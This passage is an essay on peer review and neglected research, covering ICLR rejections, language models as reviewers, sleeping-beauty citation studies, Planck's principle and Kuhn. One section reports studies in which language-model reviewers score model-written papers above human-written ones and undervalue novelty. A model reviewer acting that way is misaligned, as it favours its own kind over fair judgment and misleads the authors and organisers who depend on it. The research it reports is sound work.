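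The list also leaves out papers that vanished after rejection. Their number is surprisingly uncertain, even though ICLR publishes its rejected submissions. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that 71% of 24,900 rejected submissions disappeared from the scholarly record. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) matched 70% of rejected submissions to a later record, leaving 30% missing. They excluded withdrawn papers, which authors may be more likely to abandon, and the two studies may differ in how thoroughly they searched. Any estimate of what ICLR lost depends on which figure is right. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) follows 10,625 rejected ICLR submissions to compare rules for rescuing papers.

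It is unclear whether reviewers were hostile to the surviving papers that changed a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers* finds that review scores were unrelated to a measure of later disruption. The 280 papers that ICLR rejected and then accepted in a later year were almost exactly as disruptive as those it had never rejected. But *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that reviewers gave more disruptive papers lower scores. The studies used different data and measures of disruption, but neither found evidence that reviewers favour disruptive work.

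### Language models as reviewers

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and needed 76,139 reviews, a workload that helps explain why reviewers turn to language models. If these models gave conventional work higher scores, they could put unconventional papers at a disadvantage wherever reviewers used them.

LLM reviewers seem to give less weight to novelty than human reviewers do. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The human reviews emphasised novelty and clarity, while the model's emphasised empirical rigour and implementation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not.

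A reviewer can ignore novelty without penalizing it. Such a reviewer might also ignore how fashionable an idea is, which could help an old, unpopular agenda backed by careful experiments, but would do less for one that so far consists of arguments.

Language models may also judge novelty by different criteria than human experts do. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts and models compared research questions by how non-obvious they were. Pairs of experts agreed 60% of the time and pairs of models 52%, but agreement between an expert and a model fell as low as 22%. The models may have favored questions phrased as filling a gap in the literature. The human evaluation covered only 50 samples, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

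Language models may also prefer their own style. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes simulations in which language models scored model-written papers higher than human-written ones. When human judges compared 15 pairs with especially large gaps in score, they preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the model's paper 33%. Some papers that the models repeatedly scored low had received middling reviews from people at ICLR, which had accepted one of them.

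Human reviewers are a weak standard for judging language models. *Pre-review to Peer review* found that language models, like human reviewers, gave lower scores to more disruptive papers. The study also tested how well each could identify papers that would reach the top 1% for citations. In pairs of one such paper and one other, human scores ranked the highly cited paper higher 57% of the time, compared with 60% for one model and 53% for another. The sample deliberately included highly cited papers that reviewers had missed, so the test understated how well people normally do. But it gives no reason to think that removing the models would rescue many neglected papers.

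The more serious difference may be that models agree with each other more than people do. *APRES* (2026) repeats the NeurIPS comparison with committees of language models and finds that they disagree less often than the human committees did, especially if the models come from the same family. This would be an improvement if the models were right, but if they share a blind spot, an author can't avoid it by resubmitting to another venue that uses a similar model. Conferences could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, or by leaving the final decision to people who sometimes disagree with the models.

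All of these tests used models much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may judge novelty better. None of the tests gave models two papers of equal merit, one that agreed with the field's dominant view and one that didn't. Mahoney's experiment, which used papers with identical methods and reversed results, would be easy to repeat on a language model.

### When authors write for the reviewer

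Authors will learn what automated reviewers like. Liu and colleagues model this as a game between two populations. Authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed at getting accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on easily checked signs of merit. Human and automated reviewers can use either strategy.

Let *x* be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The advantage of aiming at acceptance is α + β*y*, and the advantage of proxy assessment is γ + κ*x*. Here α and γ are negative, because exploration and careful review are worthwhile when everyone else practises them. β and κ are positive and large enough to reverse this when nobody else does. Each side therefore has a tipping point:

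*y*\* = −α/β and *x*\* = −γ/κ

Suppose authors gain one unit more from exploring than from aiming at acceptance when all reviews are careful, and 1.5 units less when none are. Then α is −1, β is 2.5, and authors start to prefer aiming at acceptance once 40% of reviews rely on proxies. Suppose also that reviewers start to prefer proxies once half of authors aim at acceptance, because the number of submissions makes careful reading too much work. If 30% of authors aim at acceptance and 30% of reviews rely on proxies, both shares shrink towards zero. If the shares are 60% and 50%, both grow until nobody explores or reads carefully. When only one share is past its tipping point, the outcome depends on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

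As in Akerlof and Michaillat's model of paradigms, a temporary push can have a permanent effect. A conference could audit reviews and reward careful ones for a few years, then stop once both shares had fallen far enough. A weaker reform would have no lasting effect. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so nobody knows how close any real conference is to a tipping point. Their model also treats exploration as more valuable regardless of whether the ideas are correct.

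The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to discourage careless submissions. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 meeting, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The two previous editions drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

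A limit of five doesn't affect an outsider with one unusual idea, but losing anonymity could hurt them badly. In *Let's Talk Peer Review*, Mandrola describes an experiment in which reviewers saw a paper under a junior researcher's name, a senior researcher's name or no name. The share of positive reviews was 10% with the junior researcher's name, 24% with no name and 59% with the senior researcher's name. If STOC's reviewers behaved like this, naming authors would more than halve an unknown author's chance of a good review and more than double a famous author's.

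Evidence from real conference decisions suggests a smaller effect. Ibrahim and colleagues studied ICLR papers near the acceptance threshold, where area chairs have the most discretion. Reviewers there aren't told who wrote a paper, but a preprint can reveal it. At equal scores, chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often, by 3.4 percentage points where a preprint had made the authors identifiable and by 0.2 points where none had. STOC displays authors' names, so the effect there could be larger.

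The chairs may have been using affiliation as an accurate clue to quality. Ibrahim and colleagues compared citations and other later outcomes for accepted and rejected papers, and found no evidence that papers from less prestigious institutions had faced a higher bar. But even if affiliation usually predicts quality, relying on it hurts the exceptions, such as an unknown author with a correct idea. STOC's video might help such an author by showing reviewers that the author understands the proof. It won't help someone who never submits for fear that colleagues will notice a rejection, which anyone can do by comparing the public list of submissions with the final programme.

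## Papers whose importance was recognised late

Some papers pass peer review but attract hardly any citations for years, even decades, and then a great many. Researchers who study citations call this delayed recognition, and the papers sleeping beauties. In each case, it looks like a field overlooked something valuable. If sleeping beauties were common, a funder would have reason to distrust a field's opinion of unpopular work.

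Anthony van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper recognised late, worked on research evaluation and often met scientists who said that nobody cited their papers because the papers were ahead of their time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose 1865 discoveries about heredity in plants went unappreciated for 34 years. To answer these scientists, van Raan had to find out how often such claims turn out to be right.

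### The count depends on the definition

In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) looked for papers that averaged at most one citation a year for up to ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. Of about a million papers from 1988, only 48 met this test with a quiet period of the full ten years. Allowing up to two citations a year in that period added another 311. With looser thresholds, van Raan estimated 100 to 1,000 cases a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all papers. The count is most sensitive to the number of later citations required. Doubling that number divides the count by about 100, according to van Raan's fitted equation.

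Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better Late Than Never?*, tried several definitions on about 450,000 papers from 1980, which they followed until 2000:

| Early citations allowed | Later success required | Papers found |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in three years | 100 citations | 77 |
| At most 2 in five years | 100 citations | 29 |
| At most 1 in three years | 50 citations and ten times the journal's average | 60 |
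| At most 2 in five years | 50 citations and ten times the journal's average | 16 |

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, argue that papers recognised late are marginal, based on a count of 60, or 1.3 in 10,000. They describe the quiet period before recognition as five years, but 60 is the count for three years. The five-year count is 16, or about 0.4 in 10,000.

Whether a paper counts as recognised late can even depend on how self-citations are treated. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, first used the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, checked whether that paper was itself a case. By 1990 it had 21 citations, too many for Garfield's criterion of at most ten in the first decade, but 16 of them came from Garfield. Without self-citations, it had ten in 25 years, followed by 20 in the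 four years from 2007. Mir and Ausloos conclude that it is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, though the smallest burst that van Raan counted was 21 citations.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient. Plot a paper's citations year by year, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that number, or by 1 if the paper had none. The sum of the results is the beauty coefficient:

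*B* = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Take an invented paper that peaks at ten citations in year 5:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Divide by | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Contribution | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

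The paper scores 8. The gap is four citations in each of years 2, 3 and 4, but it adds less to the score each year because people have started to cite the paper. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores 0, and one that gathers them faster than that scores below 0.

If a paper has no citations before a peak of *P* in year *T*, the sum comes to *P*(*T* − 1)/2. A peak of 50 citations in year 10 gives 225, as does a peak of 25 in year 19. The score combines how long a paper went unnoticed with how many citations it received in its peak year, so a high score can come from either.

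Ke and colleagues calculated the score for 22 million papers with at least one citation. The scores ranged from below zero to 11,600, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance doesn't explain the high scores. One physics paper scored 1,722, but when the researchers randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, none scored above 30.

They conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, and Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) takes this to mean that they are at least 100 times as common as van Raan's 0.01%. But the scores form a continuum, so the percentage depends on where the cutoff is set. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the formula has no parameters, but selecting papers with it still requires a cutoff. If the cutoff is the top 1%, then 1% of papers qualify by definition. That group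 begins at a score of 33. A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then peaks at eight citations scores 36, so it qualifies even though it is hardly a major work. Van Raan had also noticed that the distribution is continuous, so the two studies disagree more about which papers to call sleeping beauties than about the facts.

The score also depends on which citations are used to calculate it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated it for about 850,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09. Scientists may therefore overlook a paper that inventors are already using, or the other way round.

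### How neglected papers become popular

In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for making graphite oxide. Their paper has the second-highest score on Ke's list, 10,769, and its citations took off around 2007. Works in Progress attributes the rise to graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that can be made from graphite oxide and whose discoverers later won a Nobel Prize. Chemists in 1958 had much less use for the method, but they had not rejected it.

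Other papers became popular when a new technique made them testable or useful. Osamu Shimomura reported a fluorescent jellyfish protein in 1962 and later admitted that he had known of no use for it. Citations surged after 1994, when Martin Chalfie and colleagues showed that it could mark activity inside living cells. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, and engineering and computer science are application-oriented.

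The new readers often come from another discipline. Among Ke's top 1,000 papers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went nearly unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted it as a standard test for their algorithms.

Sometimes a single later paper, which researchers call the "prince", draws attention to the old one. The most extreme case that van Raan found was a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. Joseph Polchinski independently rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had once worked at the same institute, and Polchinski cited it. If the colleague had not remembered it, physicists would still have the idea, but Romans's paper might have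 looked like any other uncited paper.

A surge of citations doesn't always mean that people had neglected the idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper described what became principal components analysis, a way to summarise many variables with a few. The paper has a score of 3,978, and its citations took off in 2002. But by then every basic statistics course taught the method, and researchers in many fields used it. As Works in Progress explains, they hadn't been citing Pearson.

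A late surge in citations does not mean that a paper was right. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality. Physicists noticed their paper at the time, and it led to a debate with Niels Bohr and a headline in the *New York Times*. Citations rose decades later, after better lasers had made decisive experiments possible, and those experiments went against the kind of explanation Einstein preferred.

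Ke and colleagues also noticed that the highest-scoring physics papers fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. Van Raan remarks that the whole field of supergravity was dormant when Romans wrote. In these cases physicists were ignoring a subject rather than a particular author, and even Einstein's reputation didn't prevent it. That is closer to what happens to an unpopular research agenda.

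### Novel papers are slow to gather citations

Individual cases can't show whether unusual work is generally recognised later. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 articles from 2001 for fifteen years. As in the European Research Council study, they scored each article by the new pairs of journals in its reference list, giving more weight to pairs from distant subjects. One paper on how an epilepsy drug acts on cells cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, enough to put the paper in the top 1% of its field, which the study calls highly novel. About another 10% of papers were moderately novel, and the rest had no new pairs.

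They then estimated each group's odds of being among the 1% most cited papers in its field, compared with similar papers that had no new pairs:

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 3 | 3% lower | 10% lower |
| 5 | 17% higher | 4% lower |
| 10 | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

(The 3% and 4% differences are too small to distinguish from zero.)

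Hits are rare even among highly novel papers. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a hit within fifteen years, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth than in the middle.

The eventual success of highly novel papers came from other fields, where their odds of being top-cited were 95% higher than those of other papers. In their own field, they were less likely than other papers to be top-cited for the first seven years, and no more likely after fifteen. Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with resistance from established researchers. Another possible explanation is that work combining distant subjects is more useful to outsiders, who take longer to hear of it.

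Among papers in the same field with similar numbers of authors and references, highly novel ones also appeared in journals with a 17% lower Impact Factor (roughly the average number of citations that a journal's papers from the previous two years receive in a year). Without those adjustments, novel papers appeared in journals with higher Impact Factors. Wang and colleagues don't know whether editors at better journals rejected the papers or never received them. Teplitskiy's study found that editors favoured papers citing unusual combinations of journals, which is some evidence against rejection, but it covered only certain journals. Highly novel papers in leading journals were also slow to gather citations, so publication in lesser-known journals can't fully explain the delay.

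### Whether the novelty score measures novelty

All this assumes that new pairs of journals indicate new ideas. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, tested the assumption on 23,206 biomedical papers that experts had recommended and labelled. An increase of one standard deviation in the score on Wang's measure went with 3.9% fewer "new finding" labels, when it should have gone with more. The same increase in a score like Teplitskiy's, which is based on rare pairs of journals rather than entirely new ones, went with 7.5% more. Bornmann and colleagues recommend the rarity score and question the use of Wang's. The same doubt applies to the European Research Council study, which also relied on entirely new pairs.

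The experts could also label a paper "controversial", meaning that it challenges established dogma. This label is much closer to heterodoxy than any measure of novelty is. Each standard deviation increase in rarity score was associated with 10% fewer of these labels, and each standard deviation increase on Wang's measure with 2.4% more, so neither score would help much in finding heterodox work. But experts had already judged every paper in this sample worth recommending, so the results might differ for papers that experts disliked.

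A more basic objection is that scientists may not get their ideas from the papers they cite. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018), in *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References*, interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in the study of citations. Their ideas had come from practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and the references mostly served to place the ideas in the field. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) describes a further test in which Wang's measure captured only structural features of citation networks, while the rarity score overlapped with interdisciplinarity.

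Wang's measure also relies partly on hindsight, because a new pair of journals counts only if another paper cites the two together within three years. Wang and colleagues got similar results without this condition, and with other versions of the score, but all of those versions also used journals. The evidence that papers citing new combinations of journals gather citations late is therefore fairly strong, but it is much weaker for papers with original or unpopular ideas.

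### From late recognition to suppression

Papers whose importance was recognised late, known as "sleeping beauties", are weak evidence that reviewers suppress good work. They were all published, so they can't be used to estimate how often correct work goes unpublished or unfunded. Many of them also lacked a use or a way to be tested, and nobody could have supplied one at the time.

Blaming late recognition on missing techniques can be too generous to a field. In 1911 Peyton Rous showed that a filtered extract from a chicken's tumour could give another chicken cancer. A virus was responsible, but Rous couldn't isolate it, and scientists didn't appreciate the result until after 1951. Works in Progress attributes the delay largely to missing techniques. But people develop techniques for problems they take seriously, so more interest in 1911 might have produced them sooner. A citation history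 doesn't show whether a field lacked the tools because it never tried to build them.

Most neglected papers never become widely cited. In the study by Glänzel and colleagues, 21.5% of the papers had no citations after 21 years. A quarter of all papers received more than 15 citations, but only 0.3% of those uncited in their first five years did. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers stay that way "simply because they are not interesting". He is probably right, though citation counts alone can't establish it.

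Histories of neglected work and lists of famous rejected papers suffer from survivorship bias. They include ideas that were eventually recognised as correct, such as neural networks, the usual example from AI, but omit both the neglected ideas that were wrong and the correct ones that were never recognised. Suppose that a field has neglected 10,000 ideas and that ten of them are later recognised as correct. A historian who studies only those ten will find that the field was wrong every time. The historian can't tell from those ten cases how often the field was wrong overall, because that depends on how likely correct ideas are to be recognised. If the chance is 50%, there were only about 20 correct ideas, and the field was right to neglect 99.8% of the total. If the chance is 1%, there were about 1,000, and the field was wrong about a tenth of the ideas it neglected.

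To choose between these possibilities, someone would need to test a random sample of neglected ideas, whether or not anyone had since come to believe them. Citation databases make the sampling easy, but the testing would be expensive.

### Judging grantees by early citations

Suppose a funder renews grants for researchers whose papers are among the 1% most cited after two years. On Wang's estimates, if 100 of every 10,000 ordinary papers qualify, about 75 of every 10,000 highly novel ones will. After fifteen years, about 156 of the highly novel papers would qualify for every 100 ordinary ones. The funder, judging at two years, would wrongly conclude that highly novel work produces fewer top papers. Checking the journals' Impact Factors wouldn't correct the mistake, since they also depend on citations from the first few years. Asking only specialists in the researcher's own field might not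 help either, because most of the eventual readers work in other fields.

Waiting five years would remove the citation disadvantage for highly novel papers, but moderately novel ones don't have a clear advantage until year 9. Alignment funders may not have that long. Waiting would also make little difference for most research, because papers that attract no early citations rarely attract many later.

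It is reasonable to expect that a paper with few early citations will get few later ones, but a lack of citations is poor evidence that an idea is wrong. An applicant who claims to be ahead of the field should be able to say what is missing, such as an instrument, a use or readers in another discipline. The funder can then judge whether the explanation is plausible and, in some cases, pay for the missing instrument.

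## How scientists resist new theories, and when they are right to

Citation records can show that scientists ignored a paper, but they seldom show whether anyone opposed its idea. Historians and sociologists have studied opposition more directly, mostly in disputes that ended long ago. The best-known claim about it comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote late in life that a new scientific truth wins acceptance because its opponents "eventually die" and a generation grows up that is familiar with it. Scholars call this Planck's principle.

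In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that scholars had scrutinised religious and ideological resistance to discoveries but not resistance by scientists (quoted in Joshua Lederberg, *resistance to scientific discovery*, 2004). Barber blamed attachment to existing theories and methods, and social factors such as age, specialisation and professional standing. Thomas Kuhn's *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives an example of the effect of standing. Lord Rayleigh, already a famous physicist, submitted a paper to the British Association, but his name was left off and the Association at first rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer". It accepted the paper with profuse apologies once his name was restored.

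Kuhn acknowledged that some scientists resist a new theory all their lives. Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion, and Lord Kelvin never accepted the electromagnetic theory. But Kuhn denied that such people were breaking the rules of science. He argued that the confidence that makes them stubborn also makes detailed research possible. If he is right, funders who want to protect unpopular ideas need to know both how much resistance delays correct theories and what a field would lose by resisting less.

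### Older scientists do change their minds

If new theories spread only because opponents die or retire, they should spread slowly, because in a profession with forty-year careers only about a quarter of the members leave in a decade. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked instead to the young.

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on British scientists. They followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin's On the Origin of Species appeared, to 1869. Only a small minority still rejected evolution after that, so most of the older scientists must have changed their minds. Those who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average than those who accepted it, but among those who accepted it, age was unrelated to how soon they did so. Hektoen International, a journal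 of medical humanities, therefore slightly overstates the result when it summarises the study as finding that age had no influence.

Planck's own experience also fits the principle badly, as the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988. Planck's remark was about a dispute over the second law of thermodynamics, which his side won in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade other physicists, was fourteen years older.

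Messeri also studied 96 North American earth scientists during the 1960s, when geologists came to accept that the continents move. Most of the profession thought this absurd before 1966, and the few who had adopted the idea by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists caught up only after discoveries on the sea floor had made the theory respectable. Messeri's explanation is that supporting a heresy can damage a career, and senior people can better withstand the damage.

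Packalen and Bhattacharya's *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* seems to show the opposite in biomedicine. It reports that papers by younger researchers are more likely to build on new ideas. But a new idea in biomedicine is usually not heretical, so a young researcher risks little by trying it. The teams most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, perhaps because the senior author could protect the junior one. If Messeri is right, a fellowship for newcomers may attract plenty of novel work but little heterodox work, unless someone established shares the risk.

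The historical tests also suffer from survivorship bias, because they cover only theories that won.

### When an eminent scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's claim on ordinary research instead of revolutions. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, the study selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. About four in ten died suddenly, and most of the others died after a long illness.

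The researchers then defined the small subfields each star had worked in. They took the papers that the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of their life, and used a PubMed algorithm to find other papers on the same subject. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. This produced 3,076 subfields, with about 76 papers each by the year the star died.

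The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built the same way around stars who had not died. Each comparison subfield started from a paper in the same journal and year as the deceased star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations and a senior author of similar age. One match for a 1998 yeast paper by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was a hepatitis C paper by Alan Perelson in the same volume of *Science*. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the deaths, so a later difference was probably due to the loss of the star.

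Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so for every 100 papers originally published, their output fell from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's rose from 89 to about 97. The overall increase of about 5% is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. According to NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), an earlier version of the study put the co-authors' decline at about 40%. The size of that decline is therefore less certain than the rise among everyone else, which hardly changed between versions. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

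The extra papers were unusually influential. The table shows how the number of papers by people who had never worked with the star changed, with the papers grouped by how often they were eventually cited.

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
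| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

(The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.)

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on newer literature from outside it. Their papers did not overturn the subfield's accepted views. The study is therefore better evidence that dominant scientists keep out new approaches than that they keep out rival paradigms.

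### Deterred or blocked

Few of the stars had been in a position to reject outsiders' papers or grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review committee and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a luminary. In support of this, papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the death of a star in the more cited half, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the death of a less cited one.

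Blocking may still play some part. Among the more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14% after the star's death where few or none of the star's co-authors had served on NIH committees, and did not detectably rise where more of them had. This is only a correlation, and the group with well-placed co-authors is small. Counting committee seats and editorships also misses ordinary refereeing, through which a star could turn away papers without holding any office. The rise probably wasn't just outsiders taking up the star's unsolved problems and unspent grant money, since they would then probably have cited the same literature, and they mostly didn't.

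It is unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers published no more in total than they would have otherwise, because they wrote fewer papers in their old subfields. The stars had presumably contributed a great deal to their subfields earlier, and the most newcomers arrived where a star's work had already been losing momentum. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, which counts against the idea that older scientists hold science back. In an article for a general audience, Azoulay and Graff Zivin wrote that stars keep their power "a bit too long". The published study draws no policy conclusions, partly because gatekeeping may help a young field settle on shared methods.

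If outsiders mostly stay away by choice, fairer reviewing will not bring them in, because they never apply. A funder would have to approach them, or say openly that it wants proposals that ignore the leading researcher's approach.

### What a field gains from commitment

Kuhn argued that resistance to new theories helps scientists recognise when something is seriously wrong with their current one. An anomaly stands out only against a precise expectation, and scientists form precise expectations by working within one framework for a long time. If they dropped the framework at the first difficulty, they would never learn which difficulties were serious.

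The discovery of nuclear fission shows both the harm and the benefit of resisting new theories. Chemists who bombarded uranium expected to produce other heavy elements, so they chose tests suited to those. They studied the reaction for almost five years without recognising that the nucleus had split. Even after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one product behaved like barium, a much lighter element, they wrote that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet accept it. Their expectations delayed the discovery, but their exacting chemistry made the barium impossible to explain away.

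Changing frameworks also takes a lot of work, and the scientists who refuse often have the better evidence. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun. Kuhn disagrees with writers who regret that the Greeks did not listen. He argues that they had no good reason to, because the earth-centred system was more plausible and had no failures that a sun-centred one could fix. Eighteen centuries later, even Copernicus's much more detailed sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one.

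Yet Kuhn thought there would have been very few scientific revolutions if everyone had judged new theories only by the problems they could already solve. Someone has to work on a new theory before it looks better than the old one, and they do so on faith, sometimes only because the theory seems elegant. Kuhn adds that these people often turn out to have been misled. His argument supports having most of a field stay with the established theory while a few people are free to pursue a new one. Kitcher similarly concludes that some researchers should pursue a method that nearly everyone thinks is worse.

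Kuhn thought that when a framework keeps failing, its supporters begin to disagree about how to repair it, and scientists start to consider rivals. That requires tests good enough to make the failures obvious. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model of false paradigms, a wrong view can survive indefinitely if tests are weak.

### A chemist who defended his own rejection

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian physical chemist who later became a philosopher, had better reason than most to resent scientific orthodoxy. In 1914 Polanyi proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas collects on the surface of a solid. The theory assumed that the surface attracts gas from some distance and compresses it into a thick layer. The work needed to compress the gas from its pressure *p* to the pressure *p*₀ at which it would condense is

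ε = *RT* ln(*p*₀/*p*)

where *T* is the temperature and *R* a constant. Polanyi's claim was that the volume of gas on the surface depends only on ε. Measurements at one temperature therefore predict the results at any other. If a surface holds a certain volume at 300 kelvin when the gas is at 10% of its condensation pressure, then at 350 kelvin it should hold the same volume at about 14%.

The measurements agreed, but the American chemist Irving Langmuir soon proposed that gas forms a layer only one molecule thick, held in place by short-range chemical forces. Unlike Polanyi's theory, Langmuir's fitted the new electrical picture of the atom. Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin to an audience that included Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein, who thought he was disregarding what physicists knew about matter. In 1930 Polanyi and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that the attractive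 forces his theory required exist. Chemists still neglected the theory for many years. They now use theories derived from it for porous materials such as activated carbon, and Langmuir's theory where gas forms a single layer.

In 1963 Polanyi told this story in *Science* and concluded that the scientific community should not have behaved differently. The argument rests on four premises:

- Scientists need a shared view of how nature works in order to build on each other's results.
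- Most evidence against that view turns out to be false or irrelevant, so they should presume against it even when they can't explain it.
- Journals and institutions must enforce this presumption, or worthless claims would swamp them.
- Any such discipline will sometimes reject a correct theory, and dissenters have to accept that risk.

A shared view helps, but a field can make discoveries without one. Kuhn describes how early students of electricity split into schools with competing theories. One school thought electricity was a fluid, so it tried to collect it in a jar of water, which led to the Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge. Polanyi's wider account of science also leaves room for rivals. *The Republic of Science* (1962) compares the scientific community to an economy of independent people who cooperate freely, and firms in an economy do not have to agree on which product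 will succeed.

The presumption against contrary evidence is the strongest part of the case. In 2011 physicists at the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most other physicists assumed the result was a mistake before anyone had found the error, and the team later traced it to faulty equipment, including a loose cable. Suppose that one in a thousand claims of this sort is true, and that a careful experiment is 20 times as likely to support such a claim if it is true as if it is false. After one supporting experiment, the probability that the claim is true is only 2%, but after three independent experiments with the same result it is 89%. Scientists are right to discount the first contrary result, but if they disregard each one completely, as Polanyi recommended, no number of experiments can change their minds.

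A presumption should also weaken when the reasons for it disappear. Haber and Einstein objected that no known force could do what Polanyi's theory required. That was a good objection in the early 1920s, but the 1930 paper answered it. Polanyi's argument justifies the original rejection much better than it justifies chemists' persisting in it for decades.

A field can also enforce its view without denying all support to dissenters. Editors had published Polanyi's papers, and someone could have paid for a few more measurements without believing the theory. As Polanyi said, some correct theories will lose out under any rule, but a theory need not lose out if it makes definite predictions that are cheap to test. His argument is harder to answer when a test would take years or when nobody can agree on what would count as one.

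Polanyi could risk dissenting because he had made a reputation with other work, including X-ray studies of fibres. A chemist with only the adsorption theory might have left science. Polanyi also admitted that he would never have developed the theory if he had known the objections to it. He had worked it out in Hungary, far from the centre of the field, without having heard of Langmuir's theory. If everybody learns the orthodox view, people will give up on some correct theories before writing them down, a loss that Polanyi's defence doesn't account for.

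### Neural networks fall out of favour

In artificial intelligence, neural networks met long resistance, and the critics were right about a good deal. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. It adjusted the weights after each mistake. The US Navy paid for the work, and in 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious.

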